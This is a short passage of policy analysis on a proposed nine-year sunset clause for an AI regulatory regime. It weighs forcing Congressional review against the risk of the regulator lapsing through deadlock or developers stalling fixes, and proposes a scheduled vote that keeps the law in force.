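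ARI would go further than periodic review by making the whole regime expire after nine years unless Congress renews it, with a review by the congressional audit office beforehand. An expiry date forces Congress to consider whether the law still works. But if Congress deadlocked, the regulator would disappear without a vote to abolish it, and a developer could delay a costly fix in the last year in the hope that the law would expire. Congress could get most of the benefit by scheduling the review and a vote, but keeping the law in force if the vote never happens.
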